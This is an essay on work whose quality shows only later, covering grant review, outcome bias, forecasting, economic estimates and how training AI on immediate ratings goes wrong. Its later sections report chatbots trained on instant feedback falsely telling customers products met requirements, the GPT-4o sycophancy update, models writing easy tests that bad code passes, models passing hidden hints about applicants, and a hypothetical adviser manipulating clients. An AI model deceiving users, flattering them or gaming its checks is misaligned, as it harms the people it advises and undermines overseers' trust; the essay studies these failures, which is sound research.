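Research funders have to predict how important a project will be before anyone has done the work. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score applications for medical research, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer related patents, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' track records.

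In *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data for only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, and found that the scores hardly separated the productive grants from the unproductive ones. Both findings can be right, because reviewers may be able to tell a strong application from a mediocre one without being able to rank the strong ones. An agency that can fund only one application in ten mostly has to choose between strong ones.

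In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to score 25 applications, all of which had eventually won funding. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for two different applications.

Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024) tested how much the proposal itself matters in a Dutch grant competition (*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*). Half the panel members saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Seeing the full proposal made no detectable difference to the rankings. Panel members may have relied mainly on the CVs, or the summaries may have contained most of what they needed.

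All the evidence on later impact comes from applications that won funding. A panel that rejected an excellent idea would probably never find out, because the applicant might not have had the money to pursue it.

### Learning from a single outcome

A large funder can compare thousands of grants, but a company decides only once whether to buy its biggest rival, and it never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. A good executive can improve the odds but cannot control the result, which also depends on interest rates, competitors and whether a few key people stay. Jaques's time-span measure places decisions like this at the top of a company.

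Suppose that a sound decision succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 40%, and that beforehand the two are equally likely. If the decision succeeds, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | success) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

A judge who knows the result for certain may still be only 60% confident that the decision was sound. If the judge calls such decisions sound, 40% of those verdicts will be wrong. When no other evidence is coming, waiting longer won't help, so the feedback latency is infinite for any standard that requires more than 60% confidence.

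A board learns only slowly from repeated decisions whether an executive decides well. Each success multiplies the odds of this by 1.5, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The board needs to see eight more successes than failures to be 95% confident. To judge executives with a 5% error rate, it would need to see about 65 independent decisions from each. At one major decision a year, that would take longer than a career, so paying executives for a year's results rewards a good deal of luck.

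The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the success rates. If sound decisions succeed 90% of the time in a boom and poor ones 85%, a success raises the probability that a decision was sound only from 50% to 51%. Estimating the rates would require records of many similar decisions, which do not exist for an unusual merger.

Details of what happened can be more informative than the result alone. If a company merges with a rival, loses the rival's customers, and has its profits rescued by an unexpected tax cut, whoever approved the deal deserves no credit for the success. A reviewer can also examine the reasoning immediately, and may find that nobody checked the rival's debts or considered any alternative. As with retirement plans, it is easier to spot a careless decision this way than to tell which of two careful ones is better.

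### Outcome bias

People tend to infer more about a decision from its result than the probabilities justify. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of gambles and medical decisions, such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a risky heart operation, and told them how each had turned out. When the result was good rather than bad, students rated the thinking behind the decision more highly, judged the decision maker more competent, and were more willing to let that person decide for them.

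The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the result was irrelevant to whether the decision was reasonable. Students whom the researchers asked said that they should not take the result into account, but they did so anyway. In the gambles, they even judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option would have turned out badly.

Outside an experiment, observers can reasonably give the result a little weight, because they seldom know everything the decision maker knew. A success might reflect information that the executive had and the board lacked. In the example above, this possibility justifies moving from 50% to 60%. Outcome bias means moving further than the evidence warrants, for instance by treating one successful merger as proof of good judgement.

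### Trustworthy intuition

When results are so uninformative, a company might prefer to rely on experienced people's instincts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the errors of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes, started from opposite views of it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains stable regularities and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

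Experienced firefighters and nurses who care for premature babies can develop reliable intuition because they see many similar cases, the warning signs are real, and they soon find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein considered stock picking and long-range political forecasting unsuitable for intuition because the available clues predict so little. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel just as sure where there is nothing to learn.

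People can learn the wrong lesson even from quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor who was proud of sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor felt their tongues without washing between patients, and so gave them the disease. Every correct prediction strengthened the doctor's confidence. An executive who predicts that a project will fail, and then gives it the smallest budget, can gain confidence in the same way.

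Wen and colleagues' trained model did much better than guessing, so descriptions of research ideas must contain some clues to what will work. But researchers may have too little chance to learn those clues. The model was trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas with their results, more than any researcher sees. Researchers mostly see the results of ideas that they chose to pursue or that somebody managed to publish, which may be why experience helped the specialists so little. A chief executive deciding on a merger has far fewer results to learn from, and what makes a merger succeed may change from one decade to the next.

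### Long-range forecasts

Some strategic judgements are forecasts that other people can score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy fell as they predicted further ahead, approaching chance at about five years.

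Later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. With hundreds of questions, researchers could identify people who stayed unusually accurate from year to year. But most of those questions had answers within a year, so the results show that some people can forecast well over short periods, where they get plenty of feedback.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts of up to 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where specialists had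 no advantage at shorter range. A short-range test may therefore help to show where expertise improves long-range forecasts, although this evidence covers only two subjects and took 25 years to collect.

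## How much valuable work has delayed quality

Nobody has measured how much of the economy's work has delayed quality, and official statistics help little. The most detailed American source is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. A few of its items concern the long term. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" includes setting long-range objectives, and "Identifying Downstream Consequences" means working out the long-term outcomes of a change in operations. These items show that a job requires thinking ahead, but not how long it takes to learn whether the job was done well.

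Other O*NET items, such as Consequence of Error, Freedom to Make Decisions, and Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results, describe the setting of the work. High stakes do not imply a long wait to learn how good the work was. An air traffic controller's mistake may be catastrophic and obvious within a minute, while the mild harm from a mediocre reading scheme takes years to detect. Freedom to make decisions is closer to Jaques's time-span, since people with more freedom probably go longer between checks, but it has the same limitation as a guide to latency.

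Even these items are vague. *The Content Model* (2010), a National Research Council review of the database, reports that its designers defined a group of six skills, including identifying downstream consequences, with very little concrete detail. The designers also planned to record features of the organisations people work in, such as how much autonomy workers have, but nobody was collecting those data at the time of the review.

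A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics survey measures how often somebody reviews a worker's output. The bureau's *BLS Handbook of Methods* gives the examples of fast food workers, whose work may be reviewed more than once a day, and software developers, whose work may be reviewed less than once a day. In 2024, according to the bureau, 56.3% of civilian workers had a supervisor present. These figures describe how often work is evaluated immediately, but a supervisor could have reviewed the heartbeat function every hour and approved it every time, because nobody yet needed the date it failed to store.

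Economists have begun to include the delay itself in their theories. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, define feedback latency as the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge. This is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, and years for a venture capital investment. They set the cost of checking a task at

cost of checking = w × latency / S

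where S is the checker's experience and w is the checker's pay, which rises with experience. Latency raises the cost even if the check itself takes five minutes, because somebody remains liable for any mistake until it comes to light. Experience lowers the cost because experts can foresee how the work will turn out. But if a checker with twice the experience charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more. The assumption about foresight is also doubtful for some work, since the specialists who predicted which AI research ideas would succeed did no better than chance.

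Catalini and colleagues define the "verifiable share" as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people and that people can afford to check. Calculating it would require knowing how long the quality of each task takes to become clear, which no survey records.

### The RL Feasibility Index

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much valuable work can be judged only by its delayed consequences, although it studies a different question. It estimates how easily developers could build a reinforcement learning (RL) environment for training AI on each task. Its RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 American occupations, all from the Department of Labor's database.

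An AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first classified each task by whether it requires a physical body. The 43.9% of tasks classified as requiring one received an index of zero. The model then scored the other 10,045 tasks from 1 to 10 on each of eight items, with 10 the most favourable for training.

| Item | Mean | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| How objectively somebody can verify the result | 5.2 | 3 |
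| How cheaply software can simulate the setting | 5.6 | 4 |
| How much of the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 | 4 |
| How similar one instance of the task is to the next | 4.4 | 3 |
| How few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 | 4 |
| How frequent, prompt and specific the feedback is | 5.9 | 4 |
| How easily software can use the necessary tools | 6.6 | 5 |
| Whether the task leaves a product that somebody can grade | 6.6 | 5 |

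The index is the average of the eight scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

The index averages 52 for the non-physical tasks. It averages 34.2 for executive positions, the lowest of any seniority level, compared with 42.9 for mid-level positions and 37.0 for entry-level ones. This fits the evidence that strategic decisions take a long time to judge. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink attribute chief executives' low scores to subjective standards of success and settings that are hard to simulate. Both could lower the index even if feedback were immediate.

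On the feedback item, a score of 1 means that feedback is rare, delayed and holistic, and 10 means that it is continuous and immediate for every step. The lower quartile was 4, so at least a quarter of non-physical tasks scored 4 or less. The item combines delay with detail, so we can't conclude from this that about a quarter of office work has delayed quality. A task might score 4 because its only feedback is a pass or fail that same afternoon, or because its feedback is a thorough report that arrives the next year.

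The feedback score also has a correlation of about 0.9 with the verification score, so the two scores can barely distinguish the museum inventory, which is laborious to check but involves no wait, from the apple graft, which is easy to check after years of waiting. The correlation may arise because tasks that are hard to verify often have slow feedback in real life. Alternatively, a general impression of each task may have influenced all eight scores, since the model gave them in a single response. One underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight scores.

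A more basic difficulty is that the item concerns feedback during training, which can come from an AI judge. The scoring model was instructed to allow for progress in AI judging over the next five years. A task might therefore score high on feedback because a judge could grade it immediately, even if the grade had little to do with how the work turned out. Mental health counsellors, family therapists and substance abuse counsellors all have an overall index 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, though it can take years to learn whether a client has stayed sober. They are above the median partly because so many occupations consist largely of physical tasks, which lowers the median.

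Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other models. The new scores correlated with the originals at 0.97 for occupations and at 0.87 to 0.90 for single tasks. This shows that the scores are reproducible, but the models may all make the same errors about jobs. The models also differed in how high they scored tasks, with GLM-5.3 giving non-physical tasks an average index of 59.6, so the share of tasks below any fixed cut-off depends on which model does the scoring. A better test would compare the feedback scores with recorded delays, such as the time between an operation and the first sign of a complication.

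Physical tasks score zero regardless of how long their quality takes to show. Washing dishes scores zero, and so do plumbing a buried pipe and waterproofing a basement.

### A figure from wages

The same data can be used to make a rough estimate in money. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an earlier measure of exposure to language models, based on whether a model could halve the time a task takes. They split occupations into four groups, using the median of each measure, and linked them to 93.7 million jobs held in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The job records came from public professional profiles.

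One group contains 48 occupations that are highly exposed to language models but hard to train on. It seems a natural place to look for delayed-quality work, since a model can produce the output but training has trouble improving it. The group has 5.4% of positions, with average pay of $122,970 compared with $93,783 overall. Its share of all pay is therefore

5.4% × 122,970 / 93,783 ≈ 7%

The group includes some people for reasons other than delayed quality, so its size does not measure how much work has delayed quality. Musicians are in it, and much of the disagreement about music is a matter of taste. Microbiologists are in it partly because their laboratory work is physical and scores zero. Chief executives make up 45.8% of the group's positions, or about 2.3 million people, most of whom presumably run small firms. Without them, the group would have less than 3% of positions.

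The 7% figure is also neither a lower nor an upper bound. The group that scores high on both measures contains 75.2% of all positions. Computing jobs have the highest average index of any broad category, yet code can pass its tests and still be hard to change. Builders and others with mainly physical jobs are also outside the group of 48, even when their mistakes take a long time to appear. These workers are probably less likely to have a professional profile.

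Another problem with splitting at the median is that it ranks occupations only against each other. If feedback in every job took twice as long, the calculation would still give 7%.

### An estimate from national accounts

Another approach is to start with the size of each part of the economy and guess what fraction of its work has delayed quality:

total = sum of (share of GDP × fraction with delayed quality)

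The shares below are approximate figures for the United States in recent years. Education includes public schools. Research and software are done in many industries, and they overlap, so their shares are especially rough. The fractions are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own.

| Part of the economy | Share of GDP | Low fraction | High fraction | Contribution, in % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
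| Health | 8% | 20% | 70% | 1.6 to 5.6 |
| Education | 5% | 30% | 90% | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 7% | 10% | 50% | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Construction | 4% | 20% | 70% | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Research | 3% | 60% | 90% | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Software | 3% | 30% | 80% | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| Everything else | 70% | 5% | 20% | 3.5 to 14.0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 10.8 to 35.5 |

In health, the low fraction includes prevention and the treatment of long-term illness, and the high one adds most surgery and diagnosis. Both leave out billing and much everyday nursing care. In education, the low fraction includes only teaching meant mainly to prepare students for something later, while the high one includes almost everything except administration and looking after children. In finance, both fractions include long-term lending and investment, only the high one includes insurance and most advice, and neither includes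 payments.

The low fraction for construction includes foundations, waterproofing and other work that the next trade covers up. The high fraction adds most of the structure. Most research counts under both fractions, though a few results, such as machine-checked proofs, are clearly correct immediately. For software, the low fraction is meant to include code that other people will build on, and the high fraction excludes only short-lived programs and simple ones that tests can cover fully. "Everything else" includes senior management, law and government policy, but also much work that anyone can judge the same day.

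On these assumptions, delayed-quality work makes up between 11% and 36% of the economy. Little of the uncertainty comes from the shares of GDP. If software were 4% of the economy instead of 3%, the high total would rise by only 0.6 points. "Everything else" accounts for more than 40% of the gap between the low and high totals, because nobody has studied feedback latency in most of those jobs.

GDP is also an imperfect measure of the value of work. It includes the returns on buildings and machines as well as people's labour. National accounts value most private work at the price the buyer paid, usually before the buyer could know its quality, so a roof that will leak in its sixth year adds as much to this year's GDP as an equally priced roof that won't. The accounts value public schooling mainly by what it costs to provide, whether or not the pupils learn anything.

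So far, every task has counted as either wholly delayed or not delayed at all. In practice, an immediate evaluation usually reveals part of the quality. Let D be the share of work in delayed-quality tasks, h the part of its quality that stays hidden at completion, and k the part that stays hidden in all other work. The hidden share of the whole is then

D × h + (1 − D) × k

| Assumption | Low | High |
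|---|---|---|
| All or nothing (h = 100%, k = 0) | 11% | 36% |
| Half of the quality hidden in delayed tasks, none elsewhere (h = 50%, k = 0) | 5% | 18% |
| Most of it hidden in delayed tasks, a little elsewhere (h = 80%, k = 20%) | 26% | 41% |

Raising k by ten percentage points adds between six and nine points to the total, because ordinary tasks make up most of the economy. Small hidden faults in work that looks easy to judge may therefore affect the total as much as which jobs are classed as delayed. Someone who thinks that hardly any work has delayed quality, or that most of it does, would have to defend more extreme assumptions than these.

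### Benchmarks that grade work on delivery

AI developers also need to estimate how well their models do valuable work, and they usually do so by grading the finished product. The best-known benchmark of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, not including construction or education. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and produced an example of each deliverable, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared an AI model's version with the human one without knowing which was which.

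Expert graders may notice that a care plan ignores an allergy or that a spreadsheet adds up the wrong column. But nobody carries out the care plan, so the graders can only predict whether the patient would recover sooner with one version than with the other. OpenAI chose occupations partly by their total wages. The tasks are therefore "economically valuable" in the sense that employers pay people to do similar work, but total wages don't measure what a particular deliverable was worth.

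Poor predictions by graders can make a weak model look almost as good as a professional. Let q be the proportion of tasks on which the AI's version would turn out better, and a the probability that a grader picks the version that would turn out better. If there are no ties, the AI's apparent win rate is

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

Suppose the AI's version would turn out better on 30% of tasks. Graders who are right 90% of the time will prefer it in 34% of comparisons, but graders who are right 60% of the time will prefer it in 46%. Grading errors also make a strong model look worse than it is. If its version would turn out better on 70% of tasks, graders who are right 60% of the time will prefer it in only 54%. A win rate near 50% may therefore mean that the model matches the professionals or that the graders cannot tell which work is better.

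If the visible signs of quality mislead graders, so that they pick the better work only 40% of the time, they will prefer a model in 54% of comparisons even though it is better on only 30% of tasks. This could happen if AI versions were more polished or more confident than their contents deserved. Something similar happened with the AI research ideas that reviewers rated highly before anyone tried them.

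The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects and tests whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. This standard is demanding and resembles the decision that leads to payment. But clients also accept work on delivery, so they can miss the same late faults. To measure later quality, a benchmark would have to put both versions to use, as Patel and colleagues did with code.

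### Training data and the pace of automation

If tasks with slow or sparse feedback provide less useful training data, AI should take longer to learn them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, built an economic model of this process. In the model, doing a task produces data about it, the data make AI better at the task, and employers use AI once it is cheaper than a worker. The productivity of AI at task i is

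ψᵢ = fᵢ × (Dᵢ)^η

where Dᵢ is the stock of data about the task and η, a number between 0 and 1, represents diminishing returns to data. The factor fᵢ reflects how fast the task yields useful data. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that it is low for long procedures with sparse rewards and for tasks that are hard to verify.

They predict that automation may be rapid at first but will eventually slow down. With a fixed amount of computing power and other capital, AI's output at a task is proportional to its productivity, and this output is also what adds to the data. The data therefore grow at a rate proportional to D^η. This makes the stock of data grow in proportion to t^(1/(1−η)), where t is time, and productivity in proportion to t^(η/(1−η)). In the long run, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as AI's productivity rises:

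share of tasks done by people ∝ t^(−η/(1−η))

If η is 0.2, a value the researchers use in their illustrations, the exponent is −1/4, so the human share halves only when the time elapsed since the start grows 16-fold. If η is 0.5, the share halves each time that elapsed time doubles. In one simulation, about 95% of tasks were automated before the slowdown became noticeable.

The factor fᵢ has a large effect on how long a task takes to automate. Suppose η is 0.2 and the economy needs a mixture of tasks that cannot easily replace one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If one task has half the fᵢ of another, the formulas imply that it will eventually have about two-thirds as much data. They also imply that AI will be 46% as productive at the first task as at the second, and will take about 22 times as long to reach any given level of productivity at it.

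The model includes the amount of useful data but not the wait for it, because in the model data become available as soon as somebody does the task. A fixed arrival delay of ten years would be a serious problem for a developer planning a release within months, but would make little difference to the model's path over several centuries. Noisy outcomes, which cause accumulation delay, are more like a low fᵢ, since each completed task adds less information however long the developer waits.

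The model's predictions depend on whether data about one task can help with others. If it can't, and customers can easily substitute one kind of work for another, capital may concentrate on the tasks with the most data and leave some work to people permanently. If data about each task can help with every other, even indirectly, the model always ends in full automation, though progress can be uneven. Farboodi and colleagues describe a core of closely related tasks, such as software, that quickly becomes very productive. Stronger links within the core can delay automation elsewhere because they make capital more profitable in the core.

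Employers in the model also ignore the value to others of the data their work produces. When tasks are not close substitutes, a planner who counted that value would initially devote more capital to tasks with little data, accepting lower output now to learn from them sooner. This is an argument for collecting late outcomes in fields such as medicine and teaching, where one organisation may pay for the records and many others benefit.

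The slow final stage depends heavily on the assumption that capital stays fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest in more capital, output in the model grew without limit within a finite time, and AI had taken over every task by then. Developers are adding computing power very quickly. They might also find ways to learn more from each example, which would raise fᵢ, a constant in the model. The model is therefore a better guide to which tasks AI will take over first than to when.

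## What training on immediate ratings does to an AI model

A developer who cannot wait for outcomes can still train a model on people's immediate ratings, which for delayed-quality work are forecasts. When the work is advice, the rater bases much of the forecast on the advice itself, so the model can influence it. One way to see the problem is to split the rating into two parts:

rating = actual value of the advice + error in the rater's forecast

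Training makes highly rated answers more common, whether the rating is high because the advice is good or because the rater misjudged it. Raters' errors would average out over many ratings if they were unrelated to the model's answers. But an answer that exaggerates a product's benefits or leaves out its drawbacks makes the rater too optimistic, which raises the rating even though the advice is no better and may be worse. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

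### A shop where only the chatbot can see the products

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer wanted a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer bought one option or none. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, and the chatbots were smaller Llama models.

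The researchers defined the customer's real utility as

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that does not meet the requirement
- (lowest price of a suitable option) / (price paid) for buying something that does

For example, a customer who pays $1,250 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,000 gets 0.8.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. In the usual version, the simulated customer chose the better conversation right after deciding what to buy. In the other version, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as the new television turning out not to have 8K. They used two common training methods, PPO and DPO. In PPO, the model keeps producing new answers and receives a predicted rating for each, while DPO uses only a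 fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while real utility fell. Utility averaged −0.71, and because only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K when none did. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none had it. That chatbot's average utility was a modest 0.18, though no chatbot could average 1 because the shop sometimes had nothing suitable.

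The effect was worse with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO gives a model more opportunity to find answers that raters overrate. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. Training in the shop also affected unrelated tasks. On one test of recognising made-up answers to questions, the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with simulated outcomes.

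The researchers then tested two of the chatbots with 200 people, assigning each person to one at random. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
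| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers assigned the requirements, but the differences in utility and regret are too large to be due to chance.

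### How far simulated outcomes can help

Simulation helps because the model that predicts the outcome doesn't have to see the conversation. If a chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may believe it, but the claim doesn't change the simulated television. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even when the simulator makes mistakes. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own small model, the PPO chatbot still reached a utility of 0.12.

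Mistakes in the simulator can still do harm. If it wrongly predicts that a certain diet works, the chatbot will get better ratings for persuading people to try that diet. There was little risk of this in the shop, because the outcome depended on facts in a product table, and anyone with the table could have judged the advice immediately. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how ratings go wrong, but it doesn't show that a model can simulate the results of a career change.

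The researchers' theory also gives an idea of how much of the future raters would need to see. Suppose a person's benefits each year lie within a fixed range, and each year counts for γ times as much as the one before. Showing raters the first N years leaves out at most a share

γᴺ

of the possible difference in total value between two pieces of advice. If γ is 0.95, ten simulated years still leave out up to 60%.

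### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem in a real product, ChatGPT, when it released an update to the GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

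The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

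OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This fits the mechanism in the shop experiment but is weaker evidence for it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

People noticed the flattery within days, so better testing before release could have caught it. The consequences of the model's advice would have taken longer to appear. Someone who quit a job on its encouragement might not know for a year whether that was a mistake. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but some people may stay satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees with them.

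### Asking users again later

Developers could also ask people to rate advice again after acting on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension that does this (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026). When someone finishes a chatbot conversation about a subject such as travel, shopping or job applications, BITE asks them to rate it on six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. It then watches for a related event, such as a booking confirmation email after a conversation about holidays, and asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

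Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71. When people changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them (p = 0.045), often after checking other sources. This is weak evidence that trust generally falls. If the researchers tested all six qualities, at least one would produce a result this strong by chance about a quarter of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory and did not use the ratings to train a model.

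A booking confirmation also arrives long before the holiday, so the second rating can reflect what the person learned while comparing hotels, but not whether the hotel was any good. Asking later would capture more of the outcome, but people would probably remember less of the advice and fewer would answer. Even a later rating would not show what would have happened without the advice, which is why the studies of personal advice described earlier needed control groups.

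### Myopic training

Rewarding a model for later results creates a different risk, because it gives the model an incentive to influence whatever determines the reward, including the people who give it. Suppose a developer rewards a financial chatbot for how satisfied its clients are after a year. The chatbot could earn a high reward by giving good advice. It could also earn one by recommending investments whose published values rarely change, so that clients don't notice their losses, or by discouraging clients from asking anyone else for advice.

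*Myopic training* removes this incentive by rewarding each action only on immediate feedback, ignoring rewards from later steps. The financial chatbot would then gain nothing by making clients easier to please next year. But the developer also gives up next year's evidence about whether the advice was good, which is needed when quality shows only later. Myopic training also does not stop a model from flattering the rater in the current reply. The shop chatbot, which received immediate feedback, misled its customers without needing a long-term plan.

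Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep some foresight without rewarding the model for later results. They train the model only on immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests that bad code could pass, whereas the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code. The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happens later. When the researchers based it on simulated results in a loan-approval task, the model again learned to pass on hidden hints about applicants' nationality. For future superhuman models, they therefore prefer foresight to the hindsight that Liang and colleagues recommend. However, a model trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy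 whose value the overseer fails to see, and the method does not address flattery within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

### What delay costs a learner

If a developer waits for outcomes, the delay may harm learning less than one would expect. Researchers study the effect of such delays with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The learner's *regret* is the difference between what it earns and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option.

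Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that if the average payoffs stay the same, a learner can keep its expected regret within

regret without delay + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results for option i that are outstanding at once.

Suppose a clinic has two treatments, one that works for 60% of patients and one that works for 50%, and doesn't know which is which. It treats ten patients a week and learns each result after a year, so it is never waiting for more than 520 results. The delay therefore adds at most 0.1 × 520 = 52 failed treatments, even over twenty years and 10,400 patients. This works because the clinic keeps treating patients while it waits. If it waited for each result before treating the next patient, it would learn from only one patient a year.

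Delay does more harm when the payoffs change. In the clinic, a result from last year is as informative as a new one if the treatments' success rates stay the same. If the better treatment can change, old results may point to the wrong one. For this case, Joulani and colleagues could guarantee only that regret stays within a multiple of its limit without delay. For typical algorithms, waiting for 99 results at once makes the guaranteed limit ten times as high. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a tighter limit, but the extra loss from delay still grows the longer the learner continues.

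Frequent model replacement is a serious problem for AI developers who want to learn from delayed results. If a developer replaces its model every quarter, the two-year results of today's advice will arrive eight generations later and may reflect mistakes that the newest model no longer makes. The results could still show something lasting about the world, such as which debt repayment plans people manage to follow, and a new model can learn that as well as the old one could.

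A popular chatbot has so many users that its developer can overcome much of the noise in their results. It takes about 6,800 independent results to tell, with a 5% risk of error, whether a kind of advice succeeds 52% or 50% of the time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so for common questions the developer could begin tracking that many cases within days, if users agreed to report what happened. It would still have to wait two years for two-year results. For a rare decision such as a merger, there might never be enough cases.

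Developers avoid most of these problems by choosing tasks that a program or another AI model can grade immediately. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because training compares successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task. A model can try to fix the same bug 128 times from the same starting point. Career advice is hard to train this way because a person can't try 128 jobs from the same starting point and report which worked out best.

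### Does missing feedback limit AI progress?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI able to do AI research by itself would not quickly lead to a system that is superhuman at everything, because models become good at what they can practise. For most work, developers have writing about the task but no record of people doing it, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until real people respond to something. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A laboratory cut off from the economy would improve its scores on its own tests but have little evidence of whether its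 models had become more useful.

Reed concludes that developers will have to get the missing data by deploying models throughout the economy. Even that may not be enough for tasks whose quality shows only later, because deployment produces quick reactions before it produces good evidence about long-term results. The thumbs-up ratings that went into the GPT-4o update came from real users, and they seem to have made the model worse.

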